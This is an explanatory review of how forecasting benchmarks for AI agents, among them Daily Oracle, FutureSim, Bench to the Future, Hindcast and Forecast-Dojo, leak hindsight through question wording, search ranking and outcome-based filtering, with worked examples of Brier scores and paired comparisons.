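Questions written from news articles can give away their answers. A newspaper will report that schools are closing in one state, but not that schools in another are open as usual. A question based on such a report tends to describe something very unlikely, in detail that only a reporter could supply. One Daily Oracle question asks whether, in early November 2024, someone in Detroit will find a body in a trash can on one particular block of Omira Street. A sensible forecaster would have answered "almost certainly not", but one who knows that the questions come from news articles has good reason to say Yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90 percent of Daily Oracle's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, though they call this estimate subjective and would like to see a better measure.

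The wording of a question can also reveal that the answer is No. One question is whether the prosecution's key witness in the New York hush-money trial will "be someone other than Michael Cohen". The model had to turn an article about Cohen's role into a question with the answer No, and it did so by naming the actual witness in the question.

To find out how much these habits reveal, Paleka and colleagues trained a small classifier on some of the questions and tested it on later ones. They used DeBERTa, a model from 2021 that could not have known the events, and gave it no news. Their appendix reports these accuracies:

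| Questions | Guessing | Small classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Daily Oracle, four options | 25% | up to 80% |
| The same method with a newer model and better prompts, four options | 25% | 55% |
| Metaculus, yes or no | 50% | 55% |
| Manifold, yes or no | 50% | 59% |

In the main text, they instead give a figure of over 80 percent for Daily Oracle's yes-or-no questions. The two passages are hard to reconcile, but both figures are far above chance and well above the scores of Dai and colleagues' eight models on questions from 2024. The best of those models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 64 percent on true-or-false and 62 percent on multiple choice. The comparison is rough because the test periods may differ, but it suggests that the large models missed most of the hints, probably because they had not trained on thousands of similar questions as the classifier had.

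Hindsight can also remove questions from a test. In 2024, someone could reasonably have asked what a company's revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025. If the company shut down early in 2025, the right answer is zero. But newspapers write little about defunct companies, so someone writing questions from the news of late 2025 is unlikely to ask about it. This is survivorship bias, which researchers have long studied in records of investment funds, where failed funds drop out of the data.

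The effect on scores can be large. Suppose 5 out of 100 small companies will fail within a year. A forecaster who gives each company a 5 percent chance of failing scores 0.0475, slightly better than the 0.05 of a forecaster who gives each a 0 percent chance. If the five failures drop out of the question set, the first forecaster scores 0.0025 and the second gets a perfect 0. Checking the questions one by one would not expose this problem, because each question is sound on its own.

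### Hints in FutureSim's questions

Goel and Geiping, two of the audit's four authors, later helped build FutureSim. Most of FutureSim's questions are answered with a name rather than Yes or No, so the existence of a question reveals less about the answer. An agent asked who will be appointed to a post can infer that somebody will be, but not who.

The sample questions that Goel and colleagues print differ a good deal in how much they reveal about what happened. The questions about the Super Bowl winner and the silver medalist in the Olympic downhill reveal almost nothing, because both events were scheduled long in advance. The question about Nepal's new prime minister reveals a little more, because agents can see that it resolves on March 6, 2026. An agent that trusts this date can infer that Nepal will have a new leader and that the choice will be clear by then, which makes weeks of bargaining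 after an election less likely.

The most revealing example is the discarded question about the measles review, which gives the exact date of the meeting and the number of countries under review. Hardly anyone could have worded it that way in December 2025. The researchers removed it because the answer was clear too early, not because of what the wording revealed.

This can penalize a forecaster that takes such questions at face value. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, often lowered its score by putting some probability on outcomes such as "no new appointment". On an open question, that would often be sensible. Suppose an agent puts the chance that nobody will be appointed at 30 percent, and candidate A's chance at 60 percent if somebody is. It gives A 0.42 and "no appointment" 0.30, and scores 0.57 if A gets the job. An agent that accounts for the question existing only because somebody was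 appointed can give A the full 0.60 and score 0.84.

A hint of this kind seldom gives away the name, and even the best models missed most of the questions. But a set of such questions tests whether an agent can predict who will get the job and hardly tests whether it can predict that the job will change hands, which people often need to know first.

### Repairs and what they leave

FutureSim refined a method developed by Chandak and colleagues, who concentrated on removing answers from the wording of questions. They built their training set, OpenForesight, from 248,321 articles. DeepSeek V3 wrote up to three questions about each article, with background, a resolution rule and a short answer copied from the article. Llama 4 Maverick then rejected 60 percent of the 744,963 candidates, most often because the article did not clearly support the answer. It also picked the best remaining question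 from each article.

Over 40 percent of the selected questions contained the answer, even though the instructions forbade this. Llama replaced the revealing phrases with more general ones or rejected the question, and this eliminated about 90 percent of these cases. A search for the exact answer caught the rest. The researchers then dropped questions that had numeric answers or resolved before 2024, which left 52,183.

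Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, became worse at forecasting after training on 30,000 unedited questions, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the text. Training on 30,000 edited questions improved its forecasts, and training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter improved them more.

A question can reveal that an event happened even after editing removes the answer. One of the project's questions asks who will give Harvard one week to hand over records on its exchange visitors by July 23, 2025. Another, in the project's blog post, *OpenForecaster*, asks who will be named chief executive of Procter & Gamble by the end of that month. The first reveals an ultimatum and how long Harvard will have to respond, and the second suggests a change of leadership. The automatic check that a question is "forward-looking" does not catch this, since a model can put any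 past event into the future tense. The researchers also read each question for their 302-question test set and rejected those that were ambiguous, too local, already settled or not yet resolved. The rule against local questions would exclude the one about the body in Detroit, but none of the rules excludes questions that nobody could have posed before the event.

Another fix is to pair questions that have opposite outcomes. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) also generated questions from news, and slightly altered some of them to get similar questions that resolved the other way. Answering Yes to every detailed question then no longer works. But the altered question is as oddly specific as the original, so nobody would have asked it either. In the audit, Paleka and colleagues call this only a partial fix. Daily Oracle's alternating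 Yes and No questions have the same weakness, and the question about Michael Cohen shows that the alteration itself can hint at the answer.

To prevent logical leakage, the audit recommends admitting a question only if every possible outcome could be verified by the time of the test. Under this rule, the question about Queen Elizabeth could not have been used until April 2026, and the one about Sudan could not be used until 2036. The rule eliminates logical leakage but leaves fewer questions, most with short deadlines. It also doesn't remove hindsight from questions written from news articles. The question about whether a body would be found on Omira Street satisfies the rule, for example, because either answer could be checked by December 2024. Some later benchmarks avoid hindsight by using questions written from calendars published before the event.

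### The case for using news

Questions that people write in advance also have faults. Dai and colleagues examined the 50,343 questions from five forecasting platforms that Halawi and colleagues had used to build their dataset. In a random sample of 50, only 28 percent were well defined. The others lacked a time frame ("Will Jamaica beat Mexico?"), concerned the writer's private life or had no clear meaning. Filtering left 5,516 yes-or-no questions, with an average of only 26 a month before October 2022. When Dai and colleagues repeated their test with questions from these platforms, accuracy fluctuated too much to show a trend. Some topics are also overrepresented on platforms. According to *OpenForecaster*, 81 percent of the questions in Prophet Arena, a benchmark that draws on the prediction market Kalshi, are about sports.

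Dai and colleagues claim only that their questions are better for tracking a model over time, not that each question is better on its own. The hints do less harm for that purpose, because if a hint is as useful in 2020 as in 2024, it raises the scores for both years and cannot cause a decline.

If a flaw benefits all models equally, their ranking stays the same. Chandak and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that the biases of news coverage should not affect comparisons between models. Paleka and colleagues agree that some flaws may leave rankings intact, but point out that some systems can exploit a flaw more than others. The results from their classifier suggest that a system trained on questions written from news articles would differ in this way from one that was not.

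Chandak and colleagues trained their own model, OpenForecaster-8B, on questions written from news articles. On a test set made by much the same method from other news outlets, it got a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times its size. Familiarity with this type of question may explain some of that result, but it cannot easily explain all of it, because OpenForecaster-8B also had the highest accuracy on 86 questions from FutureX, whose developers had set them before anyone knew the outcomes. However, when the researchers trained the same base model on news-written questions alone, it got no better at yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. This could mean that what it learned applies mainly to questions written from news, or only that it had not been trained to answer yes or no. Training it on yes-or-no questions written from news and retesting it on Metaculus would help to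 separate the two explanations.

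## Bench to the Future: web pages saved before the outcome was known

FutureSearch, a company that sells forecasts made by AI agents, keeps hindsight out of its questions by writing them before anyone knows the answers. It also saves thousands of web pages on each question before the events happen. Afterwards, it can have any agent forecast the events from the saved pages. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and the company has since released two larger editions.

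| Edition | Released | Questions | Simulated dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTF | June 2025 | 299 | early 2025 |
| BTF-2 | April 2026 | 1,417, all yes-or-no | October 2025 |
| BTF-3 | summer 2026 | 1,907 at first (1,515 yes-or-no, 392 numeric), 2,386 by November | April and May 2026 |

The company needs new editions because newer models have trained on text from the period the old editions cover. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues report in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (2026) that BTF-2 could not fairly test Claude Opus 4.7 because the model, which has a knowledge cutoff of January 2026, seemed to use information that nobody had in October 2025.

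### Writing and settling the questions

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models wrote the questions behind BTF-2. The models wrote them between September 27 and October 2, 2025, about events due between October 15 and December 31.

1. The researchers collected 2,500 texts as starting points. Of these, 2,000 were recent news articles and 500 were revenue forecasts for large American companies.
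2. An agent with web access read each text and proposed up to seven rough questions. Without the web, models tended to ask about plans that had already changed, such as a space mission postponed to the following year.
3. Another agent turned each rough question into a precise one with a resolution rule. This produced 14,073 questions.
4. Further agents rated every question. To stay in, a question needed the top mark for quality, for clarity and for how surely an agent could settle it later.
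5. The researchers removed duplicates, which left 1,499.

BTF-2's source articles were published before the events, unlike Daily Oracle's, but news coverage still shapes the questions. Many are about whether an institution will follow through within three months on something it has just announced, and Bosse and colleagues found that the answer to these is almost always No. Only 27.3 percent of BTF-2's questions resolved Yes. A forecaster who gives every question a 27.3 percent probability gets a Brier score of 0.198, which is a fairer baseline than the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent.

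Agents also resolved the questions, in January 2026. Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer, and Claude Opus 4.5 decided the 131 questions on which they disagreed. A human expert rechecked 100 randomly chosen questions and found four errors. Two questions had the wrong answer, and two had been given an answer when they should have been voided.

An agent that gives an event a 10 percent chance should score 0.01 if the event does not happen. If the record wrongly says Yes, it scores 0.81. If 2 percent of the recorded answers were wrong in this way, they would add 0.016 to the agent's average, which is more than the gap between the best two agents on BTF-2. Most of this error cancels out when agents are compared, as it does with the errors of FutureSim's judge. Liptay and colleagues also dropped 82 questions before releasing BTF-2, including any they thought might have the wrong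 answer. They knew the outcomes by then, so their choices could have reintroduced a little hindsight, but they removed only about 5 percent of the set.

### Old pages in a new order

FutureSearch stored an average of 10,100 pages for each BTF-2 question, and 8.7 million different pages in all. Agents reach them through RetroSearch, a tool that imitates Google. According to FutureSearch, each search works like this:

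1. RetroSearch sends the agent's query to Google, through a commercial service called Serper.
2. It looks up each result in its own database and in other archives, and drops any page it does not find there.
3. A small language model writes new preview text from the stored copy.
4. The agent receives the results in Google's usual format.

The third step prevents the kind of leak that Goel and colleagues found in Brave, where the preview text listed Olympic medalists. Every question also has its own cutoff dates, which the server enforces. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) says that no tool returns a document from after the simulated date, whatever the agent asks for.

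The first step can still leak later information, because Google ranks the results as of the day of the test. One BTF-2 question asked whether Brazil's lower house would approve a bill on recycling and reuse by the end of 2025. The house approved it on October 29, shortly before Brazil hosted the COP30 climate summit. An article from early October that linked the bill to the summit might therefore rank higher today than it did at the time. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out this problem in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* and note that RetroSearch's developers acknowledge it, but they did not measure how much the leak improves forecasts.

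Live ranking also makes the test less repeatable, even though the corpus is frozen. As newer pages fill Google's results, RetroSearch has to discard more of them, so the same query may return fewer useful pages a year later. FutureSim avoids both problems by searching its archive with a model trained before the events, and ForecastGym avoids them by saving search results in their original order.

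BTF-3 also runs on RetroSearch. FutureSearch has not announced a change to the ranking or published a paper on this edition yet, so the safest assumption is that the gap remains.

*Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) found that agents using RetroSearch did about as well on research tasks as agents on the live web. This is good evidence that the stored pages are an adequate substitute for the web. But it provides little evidence about ranking leakage, because the tasks did not involve forecasting.

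### Finding evidence and weighing it

Liptay and colleagues ran four models in the same harness with the same short prompt. Each agent had up to ten rounds of searching and reading. A typical forecast took 10 to 20 tool calls and five or six minutes, and cost between $0.14 with Grok 4.20 Beta and $0.55 with Claude Opus 4.6.

A second test examined whether the best agent was better at finding evidence or at weighing it. The models could not search this time. They all received the same research summaries, which GPT-5 had compiled from the live web in October 2025, and only had to give a probability.

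| Model | Brier score, own research | Brier score, same summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 (1,300 questions) | 0.163 |

Claude's lead over Gemini came from its research. Claude was 0.012 ahead when each model did its own research and 0.012 behind when both read the same summaries. FutureSearch's *Opus 4.6 does better research, Gemini 3.1 has better judgment* draws this conclusion.

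The claim about Gemini's judgment needs more care, and splitting the Brier score into parts helps to show why. The calibration term is Wang and colleagues' measure with the gap in each of the ten bins squared. The refinement term is the average squared gap between a bin's share of Yes outcomes and the share for the whole test, so it is high when a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. If *ō* is the overall share of Yes outcomes, then, apart from small differences within bins,

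Brier score = calibration − refinement + *ō*(1 − *ō*).

A forecaster who always says 27.3 percent has perfect calibration and no refinement, so their score equals the last term, 0.198. Grok came closest to this when it did its own research, with the best calibration of the four (0.003) and the worst refinement (0.039).

With the shared summaries, GPT-5.4's refinement rose from 0.057 to 0.068, almost equal to Gemini's 0.069, so the summaries clearly contained useful information that its own searches had missed. But its calibration term rose from 0.010 to 0.026, which more than cancelled the gain. Gemini beat GPT-5.4 on the same evidence almost entirely through better calibration, which developers can often improve afterwards by adjusting the probabilities. Gemini's advantage over Claude was mostly in refinement, which is stronger evidence of better judgment.

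The prompt also had a large effect. When Liptay and colleagues gave Gemini the same summaries with a longer prompt full of forecasting advice, its score improved from 0.141 to 0.129. That improvement is as large as Gemini's lead over Claude with the short prompt. Weighing another model's summary is also a different task from weighing evidence the model gathered itself. Giving each model the notes that each of the others had collected would more cleanly separate skill at gathering evidence from skill at weighing it.

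Liptay and colleagues also argue that the results validate RetroSearch, because its agents were more accurate than agents with the live web. This is not convincing. Gemini's 0.129, achieved with summaries from the live web, is better than any single RetroSearch agent's score. And if present-day ranking were leaking information, one would expect the offline agents to do better, so a higher score would not be reassuring. A more useful comparison is between Gemini's two scores with the short prompt, 0.143 with RetroSearch and 0.141 with the October summaries. They give no sign of a large benefit from ranking, although different models did the research. (The company also reports that replay rankings track live ones.)

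### A specialized forecaster

FutureSearch built its own forecaster using techniques such as averaging repeated runs, supplying forecasts on related questions, and adjusting probabilities based on past calibration. On the 1,367 questions that all the agents in this comparison completed, it scored 0.119 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.130. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is 0.006 to 0.017.

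Averaging alone accounts for almost half of that improvement. The plain average of four runs, two by Claude and one each by Gemini and GPT-5.4, scored 0.125. Together, those four runs cost $1.64 per question, and the specialized forecaster cost $1.68, so its other techniques improved the score further for about the same money.

Forecasting *f* when the true probability is *p* adds an expected penalty of (*f* − *p*)². A forecaster would therefore score 0.01 worse on average than one who always gives the true probability by being 10 percentage points off on every question, or by being 50 points off on one question in 25 and exactly right on the rest.

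To see what the better forecaster did differently, Liptay and colleagues had Gemini rank ten habits of good human forecasters by how prominent they were in each written explanation. Asking how the forecast might turn out wrong ranked in the top three in 38 percent of the specialized forecaster's explanations, and in under 10 percent of those by Claude, Gemini or GPT-5.4. But only the specialized forecaster used a template for its explanations, which may account for part of the difference.

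Human experts also reviewed 130 questions on which Claude had scored worst or had trailed the specialized forecaster by the most. They found serious reasoning errors in 24. Claude gave the Brazilian bill a 30 percent chance of passing, while the specialized forecaster gave it 70 percent. The bill had stalled all year, and Claude didn't mention in any of its 17 searches the climate summit that gave the government a reason to pass it.

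Another question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers would begin a new strike of at least a week by the end of December. Their union's president had warned that the next stage "will be total and there will be no going back." Claude took the warning at face value and gave a strike a 72 percent chance. The specialized forecaster gave it 30 percent, citing progress in the talks and the approaching Christmas closure. The union signed an agreement on December 23 without another strike.

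Liptay and colleagues present the comparison as free of hindsight bias because the specialized forecaster did not know the outcomes either. But the researchers did use the outcomes to choose which questions to review. If the lecturers had gone on strike, 72 percent would have seemed the better forecast. The missing searches about the summit are stronger evidence of a mistake, because they would have been an oversight whatever the outcome.

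### Why pairing reveals small differences

FutureSearch uses BTF-3 to improve its forecaster. After each change, the developers run the new version on the same questions and get the scores within hours. This costs about $1 per question, or roughly $2,000 for the original 1,907. They subtract the old version's score from the new one's on each question and average the differences. This paired comparison can detect much smaller improvements than comparing two separate averages.

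Suppose agents A and B answer four questions, and B is always 10 percentage points further from the outcome.

| Did it happen? | A's forecast | B's forecast | A's score | B's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| No | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Yes | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| No | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Average | | | 0.218 | 0.303 | 0.085 |

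Each agent's scores vary widely, because two outcomes were expected and two were surprises. If we treat the two averages as separate measurements, the standard error of the gap between them is about 0.20, so a gap of 0.085 could easily be luck. Subtracting one agent's score from the other's on each question removes most of the variation that comes from the questions, so the differences in the last column vary much less, and the standard error of their average is only 0.03.

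If two agents' scores vary equally and have a correlation of *r*, pairing multiplies the standard error by √(1 − *r*). FutureSearch found a correlation of 0.91 between the scores of one model in two harnesses. At that correlation, pairing cuts the standard error to 30 percent of its unpaired size. An unpaired comparison would need about 11 times as many questions per harness to be as precise.

The BTF-3 leaderboard has a real example. FutureSearch's forecaster scored 0.116, with a 95 percent interval from 0.109 to 0.123, and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.120, with an interval from 0.113 to 0.128. The intervals overlap heavily, yet the paired difference of 0.005 is statistically significant. Pairing works especially well here because FutureSearch's forecaster combines several agents' runs, including those of Claude Opus 5. (These scores also include numeric questions, which FutureSearch marks with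 an extension of the Brier score and counts three times as heavily.)

The developers also used pairing to test the harness separately from the model, and found that changing the harness affected the two models differently. GPT-5.5 improved by 0.009 when they moved it from their own harness to OpenAI's agent software, at about four times the cost. Switching to Anthropic's software made no significant difference to Claude Opus 4.8 at high reasoning effort, but made it 0.007 worse at maximum effort, mostly because of large misses on questions 60 days ahead.

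Pairing does not correct for related questions. FutureSearch calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, which resamples the questions as if their outcomes were independent. But 121 of the 1,499 questions behind BTF-2 concern diplomacy over the war in Gaza, and a single agreement could settle many of them. An agent that judged the chance of that agreement well would score better on all of those, so the intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

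### Tuning to the benchmark

The more often developers test changes on the same questions, the more likely they are to keep one that helped by chance. FutureSearch's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 on the earlier BTF-3 set, 0.010 plus or minus 0.003, implies a standard error of about 0.0015. If the developers tried 20 independent changes that made no real difference, each measured with that precision, the best would look nearly 0.003 better on average. Keeping that change and repeating the process would continue to improve the benchmark score without improving the forecaster.

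Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that their forecaster's accuracy and calibration on BTF-2 may partly reflect such overfitting. In an earlier version of the paper, they called its good calibration an emergent property and did not mention this risk. New questions reduce the problem, provided the developers score the forecaster on them before using them for tuning.

FutureSearch uses live tournaments as its final check. By November, its bot ranked second of 284 in Metaculus's summer 2026 bot tournament. A forecaster that had merely adapted to old questions would be unlikely to place so high, but the ranking cannot confirm that the margins measured on BTF would be the same on new questions.

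FutureSearch has a commercial interest in these results because it sells access to the forecaster that tops its BTF-2 leaderboard. It also writes the questions, settles them and runs the search tool. The BTF-2 paper declares no competing interests, though all five authors work for the company. Outsiders can download the questions and outcomes, but they must request access to RetroSearch, and FutureSearch keeps secret how its current forecaster works. The research institute Epoch AI also lists BTF-3 results, but it copies them from FutureSearch's page and leaves out the company's own forecaster, so the listing is not an independent check.

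FutureSearch has less at stake in how other companies' models compare with each other, but the BTF-3 leaderboard does not test those models under equal conditions. Claude Opus 5 ran at very high reasoning effort, while GPT-6 Astra, in fourth place, ran at low effort.

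## Replaying prediction markets: Hindcast and Forecast-Dojo

Prediction markets hold thousands of questions that people wrote before anyone knew the answers, so their wording cannot carry hindsight. Each market's daily price also serves as a human baseline. Two benchmarks from 2026 replay markets from Polymarket. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *HINDCAST*, pair them with old Reddit posts, and Ye, Wang and colleagues pair them with old news in Forecast-Dojo. (The two first authors are different people.)

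Both teams chose which markets to keep after the outcomes were known, and some of their rules depend on which side won. Hindsight can therefore still affect the choice of questions, which can distort both the agents' scores and the comparison with the market.

### Forecasting from old Reddit posts

Hindcast's archive holds 220,943 posts and 18.1 million comments from 20 Reddit forums, written between January 2024 and January 2026. They come from Pushshift, which stores Reddit in monthly files, so later edits and deletions do not change them. Hindcast includes only posts and comments with at least 20 words and a voting score of at least 5, and a post also needs three comments. The score requirement could introduce a little hindsight, because people may keep voting after the simulated date and may favor predictions that came true.

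Every call to the archive carries the simulated date, and the database returns a document only if its timestamp is earlier. This check applies to searches and to the tools that open a post, a comment thread or a user's history. Searches also skip the index for any month after the simulated date. Like FutureSim's, the search tool ranks posts by how close their meaning is to the query, so present-day popularity cannot affect the order.

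The researchers tested nine open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, all older than the test period. Each model forecast 216 yes-or-no markets from memory alone, and again after up to three rounds of searching. The simulated date was the day before the market closed or January 31, 2026, when the archive ends, whichever was earlier. For most markets the archive ended first, so the median forecast came 23 days before closing.

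| Model | Brier score from memory | Brier score with Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.234 | 0.179 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.214 | 0.184 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.261 | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.250 | 0.230 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.375 | 0.292 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.256 | 0.318 |

Retrieval improved the scores of eight of the nine models, where a lower score is better. The exception was R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose long chains of reasoning may have left too little room for the evidence in its context window. Only three of the nine models beat a constant guess, which scores 0.25, when they answered from memory, and six did with retrieval.

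Retrieval helped with sports, awards and commodity prices, which Reddit users discuss in concrete detail. It did the most harm in entertainment, where nearly all the questions ask whether a song will top the Billboard chart that week. Most songs don't reach number one, and a model without search usually predicted No. With search, the agents found fans' excited posts about a new release and treated them as evidence for Yes.

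Across the eight models with detailed logs, retrieval turned right answers into wrong ones slightly more often than it turned wrong answers into right ones. Seven of the eight still got better (lower) Brier scores, so much of the improvement must have come from more moderate probabilities. With retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B lost 91 correct answers and gained 64, but it assigned lower probabilities to its wrong answers. A wrong answer given a probability of 55 percent has a Brier score of 0.30, compared with 0.90 at 95 percent.

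Ye, Dineen and colleagues partly explain the gains in sports by saying that an agent that finds the right thread "can read the answer back". If they mean this literally, some events had ended before the simulated date, and the agent was not forecasting them. The timestamp check cannot prevent this, because it counts back from when the market closes, and a market can stay open after its outcome is public.

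In another test, the researchers gave two models simulated dates at 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of each market's life. The scores hardly changed from date to date, and the researchers conclude that the agents get most of their benefit from early posts. The archive's end date may partly explain this result. If a market ran from December 25 to February 23, its 75 percent point would be February 8, by which time the archive has ended, so an agent would search the same posts at the last two dates.

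### Keeping the markets that Reddit got right

A market can test how well an agent uses Reddit only if Reddit contains relevant evidence. Hindcast's software therefore ran five searches for each side of the 3,427 markets that had resolved Yes or No, as of each market's closing date. Qwen3-32B then labeled the results. Strong evidence for the side that won counted 2 points, weak evidence 1, and evidence against it −1. A last step weighed both sides and gave each market an overall label, and only those labeled "strong" were kept.

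This test is flawed because it measures support for the side that won. Suppose Reddit discussion clearly favors one side in each of 100 markets, and that side wins 70 of them. Agent A relies on Reddit and always gives the favored side a 90 percent chance, while Agent B accounts for Reddit's record and gives it 70 percent.

| Markets in the test | Agent A (90 percent) | Agent B (70 percent) |
|---|---|---|
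| All 100 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Only the 70 that Reddit got right | 0.01 | 0.09 |

On all 100 markets, A does no better than a constant 0.5. When the 30 markets that Reddit got wrong are removed, A looks almost perfect and beats the better forecaster. Statisticians know this effect from forecasts of storms and financial crashes. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that testing only on cases with certain outcomes encourages forecasters to overemphasize those outcomes, even when the scoring rule is proper. Selecting cases by the forecast itself does not cause this problem.

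Hindcast's actual test is milder than the example. The final label describes the quality of the evidence as a whole, so some markets where Reddit leaned the wrong way may have survived. But knowing the outcome seems to have made a large difference. The coverage test found strong evidence on all 216 markets. When Qwen3-32B forecast the same markets without knowing who had won, it found strong evidence on only 100 of them on average, though some of this gap may come from different searches. Retrieval probably helps less on ordinary markets than these scores suggest. A fairer test would keep every market with plenty of relevant posts, whichever side they favored.

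Hindcast selects markets by outcome in a second way. Of the 3,427 markets, 83 percent resolved No, and the researchers sampled the well-covered ones to get 106 Yes and 110 No. Balancing stops a model from scoring well by always saying No, but it also penalizes forecasters who know how rarely such events happen. A forecaster who gives every market a 17 percent chance scores 0.140 on the full pool and 0.354 on a balanced set, much worse than one who gives every market a 50 percent chance.

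The balancing distorts the market's apparent calibration in the same way. Ignoring the coverage test, a Yes market was about 4.8 times as likely as a No market to be among the 216. Even if traders were perfectly calibrated, about 35 percent of the selected markets priced at 10 percent would resolve Yes, making the traders look far too sure of No. Hindcast records the price at each simulated date, but its main results don't include a score for the market. Any such score would first need a correction for the balancing.

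### Forecast-Dojo: the same dates for every agent

Forecast-Dojo has 1,568 events. Some are yes-or-no questions, and others have several options, such as the possible winners of an election. Agents can search 18.8 million news articles covering March 2025 to May 2026, open the full text, and run calculations in Python. The articles come from Common Crawl News, the same public archive that FutureSim uses.

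The search tool hides any article dated after the simulated date, so the dates have to be right. Ye, Wang and colleagues took 58.6 percent of them from the page's stated publication time and 28.3 percent from the time of its last stated change. For the rest, they used the time the crawler saved the page. Only the crawl time guarantees that the text existed by then, since publishers can add to an old story without changing its date. To reduce leaks, the researchers had a language model check a sample of articles on each event for leaked outcomes, and they dropped the events where it found one.

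An agent forecasts each event on three to ten dates. If *n* is the number of days from the start of the event until two days before its close, the number of dates is √*n*, rounded and kept between 3 and 10. An event with 30 such days therefore gets five dates. The software divides the days into five equal blocks and picks one day from each, giving each day a score of

0.7 × (change in the market price) + 0.3 × (number of articles published that day),

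with both quantities scaled so that their highest value is 1. (A tiny bonus for later days breaks ties.) The article count covers all news, not just news about the event.

Forecast-Dojo prompts agents for forecasts on fixed dates, so every agent answers the same question with the same news available, and differences in scores cannot come from one agent answering later than another. In FutureSim, agents choose when to update, which also tests whether they notice that a forecast is out of date. Forecast-Dojo cannot test this because it prompts the agent for every update.

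The researchers divided the events by time. The 1,338 training events opened and closed between June 2025 and the end of February 2026, and the 230 test events opened and closed between March and May. They left out any event that crossed the boundary, which prevents an agent from training on the first half of an election campaign and being tested on the second.

### Twelve models against the market

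Forecast-Dojo scores forecasts from 0 to 2, where lower is better, and giving every option equal probability scores 0.771. Ye, Wang and colleagues ran 12 models four times on each of the 797 test dates. Research tools improved every model's score, with GPT-5.5 going from 0.698 to 0.564 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0.805 to 0.655. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score of any model, 0.546, but the market price scored 0.498. The option ranked first by market price was correct 64.5 percent of the time, compared with 57.7 percent for the top choice of the most accurate model.

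The forecasts improved as events unfolded, but the market's improved faster.

| Average Brier score (0 to 2) | First third of the event | Last third |
|---|---|---|
| 12 models without tools | about 0.77 | about 0.77 |
| 12 models with tools | 0.670 | 0.606 |
| Market price | 0.597 | 0.438 |

The first row is flat although all three rows used the same dates and questions, which is evidence that the improvement came from the news. The gap between the agents and the market more than doubled, from 0.073 to 0.168. Traders may be better at interpreting late news, or they may have sources the archive lacks, but the scores don't show which explanation is right.

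The researchers also estimated how much relevant news had appeared between two dates by counting the new, dated facts that other models had noted down. From one date to the next, the agents' scores improved by 0.007 on average when there was little news and by 0.071 when there was the most. Models that recorded more new facts tended to improve more, and improvement was more strongly related to the number of new facts recorded than to the number of searches. Because the news estimate relies on models' notes, it misses anything that no model found.

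In one version of the test, the agent records its probabilities, evidence and open questions in a notebook at each date and receives the notebook again at the next date. In the other, it starts from scratch each time. The notebook cut the cost of research for all five proprietary models, by a median of 24 percent. For GPT-5.5, the cost fell from $5.85 to $3.90 per forecast. The savings came after the first date and were largest when little had happened since the previous date, as one would expect if agents were reusing old research.

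The notebook improved forecasts for six models and worsened them for the other six. GPT-5.6 Sol had the winning score, 0.546 with a notebook compared with 0.554 without, but its share of unusable answers also fell from 4.5 to 0.5 percent. The researchers score an unusable answer as an even spread, which is roughly 0.2 worse than the model's usual forecast, so having fewer unusable answers could explain the whole improvement. When both versions gave a usable answer, the notebook made almost no difference. FutureSim's agents did worse without notes, but they had hundreds of questions to track.

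### How the filters bend the comparison

The 230 test events are what remained of nearly 14,000.

| Stage | Test events left |
|---|---|
| Resolved events in the test period | 13,920 |
| Open for at least eight days | 7,590 |
| Enough trading on most days | 423 |
| Price neither near-certain nor uninformative | 378 |
| Enough news evidence, no leaked outcome | 230 |

After the time limit, the rule about trading removes by far the most events. The rule is sensible, since a price based on two small trades is weak evidence of what people believe. But for an event with several options, the researchers counted trades only on the option that eventually won. Traders tend to neglect outsiders, so an event is more likely to fail the rule if an outsider won than if the favorite did. Removing upsets improves the scores of forecasters who give the favorite a high probability, as the market usually does.

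Suppose an event has one favorite with a 60 percent chance of winning and eight outsiders with 5 percent each. The market gives exactly these probabilities, while a more cautious agent gives the favorite 40 percent and each outsider 7.5 percent. Over many such events, the market's average Brier score is 0.620 and the agent's is 0.665, where lower is better. If the trading rule removes half of the events that an outsider wins, the averages fall to 0.455 and 0.568. The market's lead grows from 0.045 to about 0.11, even though both sets of forecasts are unchanged. GPT-5.6 Sol trails the market by 0.048, so even a much weaker effect would matter. The effect applies to the 190 test events with several options, but not to the 40 yes-or-no questions. Counting the trades on all options together would avoid it.

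The next filter removes events where the market was nearly certain of the true outcome, with an average probability above roughly 95 percent. Events where the market was just as certain of a wrong outcome stay in, which favors the agents. If traders give 97 percent to the favorite in 100 yes-or-no events and are right 97 times, the filter discards the 97 correct forecasts and keeps the three wrong ones, which score 1.88 each.

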